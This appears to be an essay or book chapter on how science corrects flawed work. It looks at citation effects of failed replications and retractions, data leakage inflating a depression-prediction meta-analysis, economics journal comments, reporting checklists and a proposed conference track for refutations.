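The press release for *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* turned a difference of 153 citations into "153 times more", as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post with the same title. In the post, Carol Ting also objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one new experiment crossed a significance threshold. A repeat can miss a real effect by chance, and the next attempt might find it.

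In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) re-ran the earlier analysis with six combinations of statistical model and citation database. Papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of them. A more detailed model, which followed citations year by year and treated each field separately, showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine, papers that replicated had more citations.

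Raff criticizes the original for using Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. In these data the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. However, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for the extra variance, and this weakens the objection. The choice of papers probably matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the data instead of 80 and could not work out how the other 59 had been dropped. The 139 match the total for the three projects, which covered 100 psychology papers and 18 and 21 others. According to the captions of the original figures, the psychology papers include only those on which experts had placed bets. That would leave 41 psychology papers and a total of 80. If so, the citation gap may depend on leaving out the other 59.

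Raff also analysed machine learning papers and found that those whose methods could be rebuilt independently received more citations, as did those that came with code. This evidence is closer to prediction studies, but a method with a leak in its evaluation still counts as reproducible if the second team makes the same mistake.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the 2021 result as one reason to expect a "feedback loop of overoptimism" about prediction models. The loop can also arise without a citation gap. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they report hearing from frustrated researchers who could not publish sound work because their models did not beat flawed results that nobody had corrected.

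### Citations before and after a contradiction

Other studies compare a paper's citations before and after the contradiction, which better tests whether the contradiction had any effect. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) and *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) both followed psychology papers from the same large replication project. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger set of failed replications.

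Two studies of economics come closer to reanalysis. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, matched replicated papers with others that had received nearly the same number of citations each year. Their definition of replication includes re-running the original analysis on the original data. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined comments in the *American Economic Review*, most of which test whether a published result holds under other reasonable analyses. Finally, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, measured what happens after a journal withdraws a paper.

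| Study | Papers | Event | Citations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Successful or failed replication | 5% to 9% lower after a failure, not significant |
| Schafmeister | 95 in psychology | Replication attempt | Little change |
| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* | 228 in psychology | Failed replication | 14% lower |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics, 111 of them refuted | Published replication | No penalty for refuted papers |
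| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 53 in economics | Published comment | No visible change |
| Mohasel Arjomandi | 11,788 in biomedicine | Retraction | From 1.3 times the citations of similar papers to 0.47 times |

A failed replication therefore reduces a paper's citations by between zero and about a seventh. Retraction reduces them far more. The drop from 1.3 to 0.47 is 64%, close to the 65% and 69% that Coupé and Reed quote from two earlier studies of retracted biomedical papers.

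Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged the trends by eye instead of testing them, so they could have missed a drop of 10%. Their other figures are clearer. The original papers averaged 74 citations a year after the comment appeared, while the comments averaged seven. In three of the leading economics journals, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers also cited the comment. The pattern was the same for comments that raised serious problems.

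#### How researchers defend a contradicted finding

A citation can also be critical, so Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, read 604 articles that cited one of five psychology papers. In each case, a group of laboratories had repeated the experiment with a sample 23 to 211 times larger and found essentially no effect. The best known was a 1998 paper on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control wears it out. The original experiment found an effect of about two standard deviations in 67 participants, while the repeat found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations in 2,141.

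The paper had 191 citations in 2015, the year before the repeat, and 199 in 2019. The share that cited it favourably went from 79% to 77%, and only 18% of the articles that cited it in 2019 also cited the repeat. Yearly citations of a paper on whether smiling makes cartoons seem funnier fell from 56 to 41, and the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%.

Researchers can have good reasons to stand by a finding, but they often don't give them. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited both experiments and still favoured the original, and only about half argued for that choice. Across all the articles that defended an original, 45 of 58 arguments were about differences between the two experiments or the conditions under which the effect appears.

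That defence is much weaker against a reanalysis, since the data are the same. Even so, the economics comments suggest that a corrected prediction score would not change more minds than a failed experiment does, because most of them reanalysed the original data and hardly anybody cited them. But economists often disagree about what a comment has shown. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed researchers on both sides, they often found no consensus on whether the original contribution still stood. Whether a test patient was also in the training set is less open to dispute than the choice of variables in a regression.

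### Leaky studies inside a meta-analysis

A researcher who never cites a flawed study can still rely on it through a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. People trust this estimate more than any single study because random errors tend to cancel in the average. Leakage mostly pushes scores up, so it doesn't cancel. If 45% of the studies overstate their results by the same amount, the plain average is too high by 45% of that amount, however many studies there are.

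Long and colleagues encountered this problem in *Predicting treatment outcomes in major depressive disorder using brain magnetic resonance imaging* (2024). Between 30% and 50% of patients with major depression don't respond to their first treatment. The meta-analysis compared how well brain scans and clinical information predict who will, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a model flags an actual positive case divided by the odds that it flags a negative one. The logarithm of this ratio was 2.53 for brain scans and 1.62 for clinical information.

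Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, checked the underlying studies. At least 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and 5 of the clinical ones (38%) described procedures consistent with using all the data to select predictors. They dropped these studies and recalculated the averages.

The logarithmic scale is hard to picture, but there is a simple conversion. If a model is equally good at catching positives and clearing negatives, and gets a share $s$ of each right, then

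$$\log(\text{DOR}) = 2\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The percentages in this table come from that formula:

| | Brain scans | Clinical information |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 2.53 (78% right) | 1.62 (69% right) |
| Without the leaky studies | 2.02 (73% right) | 1.32 (66% right) |

Van de Mortel and van Wingen conclude that the advantage of brain scans is much smaller and less certain than Long and colleagues reported. They are right that it is less certain, since the p-value is now 0.04 and the results of the remaining studies vary more than the meta-analysis had indicated. But the lead shrank only from about nine percentage points to seven, so "much smaller" overstates the change. The leaks had inflated the clinical studies too, so removing them lowered both scores.

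The corrected figures may still be too high. Van de Mortel and van Wingen judged the studies from the articles, which would not reveal data leakage in the code, and many of the studies they kept were small and used leave-one-out cross-validation. Dropping a leaky study also loses any real signal it may contain, which repairing the analysis could preserve. Long and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

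### Comments and retractions

The oldest remedy is a published comment, with a reply from the original authors. In the 1980s more than a tenth of the papers in the *American Economic Review* were comments. The share is now 2% to 3%, although every editor since 1985 told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that the journal's policy on comments had not changed. Orley Ashenfelter, one of those editors, called comments tedious to referee and thought that they count for less than other papers in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt, another, said that a comment usually leads to months of argument with the original authors, and he suspects that many critics would rather write a new paper that criticizes the old one in passing.

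Retraction has the strongest effect on citations, but it is rare and slow. The brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts and the cancer-microbiome paper both stayed in print for at least four years before they were retracted. Publishers also set a high standard for retraction. Wiley, quoted by Coupé and Reed, requires an error big enough to invalidate a paper's conclusions. A paper whose model still predicts something, but no better than logistic regression, might not meet that standard.

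Only 5.4% of later mentions of retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to an earlier finding that Mohasel Arjomandi cites. A program called the Feet of Clay Detector looks for articles that cite retracted work, and its creator has posted warnings on more than 1,700 of them. To test whether citing retracted work predicts retraction, Mohasel Arjomandi ranked 10.5 million biomedical papers by how many already retracted papers they cited. Journals retracted nine of the top 1,000 over the next 33 months, which is 22 times the usual rate. But across the full set, 84% of the papers that journals retracted cited no retracted work. Later retraction is also a poor measure of which papers are wrong, because journals leave many wrong papers in place.

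### Checklists and shared code

Kapoor and Narayanan designed model info sheets, a set of 21 questions about leakage, to stop errors before publication. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to a 32-item checklist for the whole study, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Authors can fill it in as they work, referees can ask for it, and journals can require it.

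Some of the items would have required papers to disclose facts that reanalysts had to find themselves. One is the percentage of missing data in each outcome group, which the first civil war paper did not report although more than 95% of its later test data were missing. Another is who assigned the outcome labels and how, which the papers on fingerprints and blood types could not have reported.

Most evidence that checklists work comes from other fields, where they have improved what authors report. Better reporting doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and Kapoor and colleagues do not test whether REFORMS prevents any. They acknowledge that another set of standards may seem a burden. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that checklists won't help without a change of culture. A checklist also depends on authors understanding their own methods. Hornaday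 and colleagues considered their comparison of genes exploratory rather than part of training, so they might have answered a question about leakage wrongly in good faith.

Mandatory sharing of code and data lets other researchers check a paper's results. Voluntary promises are unreliable. In one study of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, 93% did not share it. The *American Economic Review* made sharing compulsory in 2005, and since 2018 a data editor has checked that the code of every accepted paper reproduces its results. Ankel-Peters and colleagues doubt that these checks would have found the deeper coding errors behind some of the comments they studied, but sceptics can use the shared files to look for such errors later.

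### A conference track for refutations

Correcting papers is a particular problem in machine learning because researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have no permanent editors to attach a correction or withdraw a paper. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the major conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Referees would judge each critique, the criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

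Some researchers argue that critics now have only bad options. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher posted this on Twitter instead of writing a paper, believing that the field would not value one. A critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes. Conferences have also given awards to papers that other researchers later disputed.

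Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to a special track for critiques. Strong critiques can already get into the main programme, and one that questioned years of supposed progress in reinforcement learning won an award. A special track could also attract petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that referees would demand strong evidence and hear from the original authors. Earlier efforts, such as a reproducibility challenge that began in 2018, have had less prestige than the main conferences.

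The proposal favors critiques that overturn results, a bias its supporters don't discuss. Referees would reward critiques according to how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes the field's view. A careful re-run that confirms a famous result would do badly by that standard, even though the track would accept reproducibility studies. Several of the proposers also wrote refutations that the proposal presents as good examples, so they would benefit from a more prestigious place to publish such work.

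### The limits of correction after publication

The same bias affects reanalysts in general. Esther Duflo, another former editor of the *American Economic Review*, says the journal publishes comments when they overturn results in very influential papers or contribute a new method. A reanalyst who finds nothing wrong may therefore spend months on work that is never published. In Coupé and Reed's sample, 54% of the published replications refuted the original, as judged by the replicators. That figure probably overstates the failure rate, since refutations are easier to publish.

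Reanalysts also make mistakes. Wang's correction of the first civil war paper repeated that paper's data leakage, so it gave readers a second reason to believe in complex models.

Re-running also comes late. The award-winning critique of reinforcement learning examined papers up to six years old, and by then other researchers had built on them. Only studies with available data can be re-run, so researchers who share their data take a risk that others avoid. If they expect critics to search their files for errors, and journals to publish only the errors, they have a reason to keep the files private.

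Raff found that machine learning papers with public code were cited more, though this may be because good papers are more likely to come with code. Coupé and Reed cite a study in which a retraction reduced citations to the authors' earlier work by 6.9% a year, except when the authors had reported the error themselves. Authors may therefore lose less than they fear by admitting a mistake.

Re-running a prediction study's code is far cheaper than recruiting participants again for a psychology experiment, and Kapoor and Narayanan believe that researchers could avoid the vast majority of errors in prediction studies if they knew what to look for. Both are reasons to check the work before publication. A reviewer found the leak in Hornaday and colleagues' study of premature birth while the paper was still a manuscript, so it never needed a comment or a retraction.
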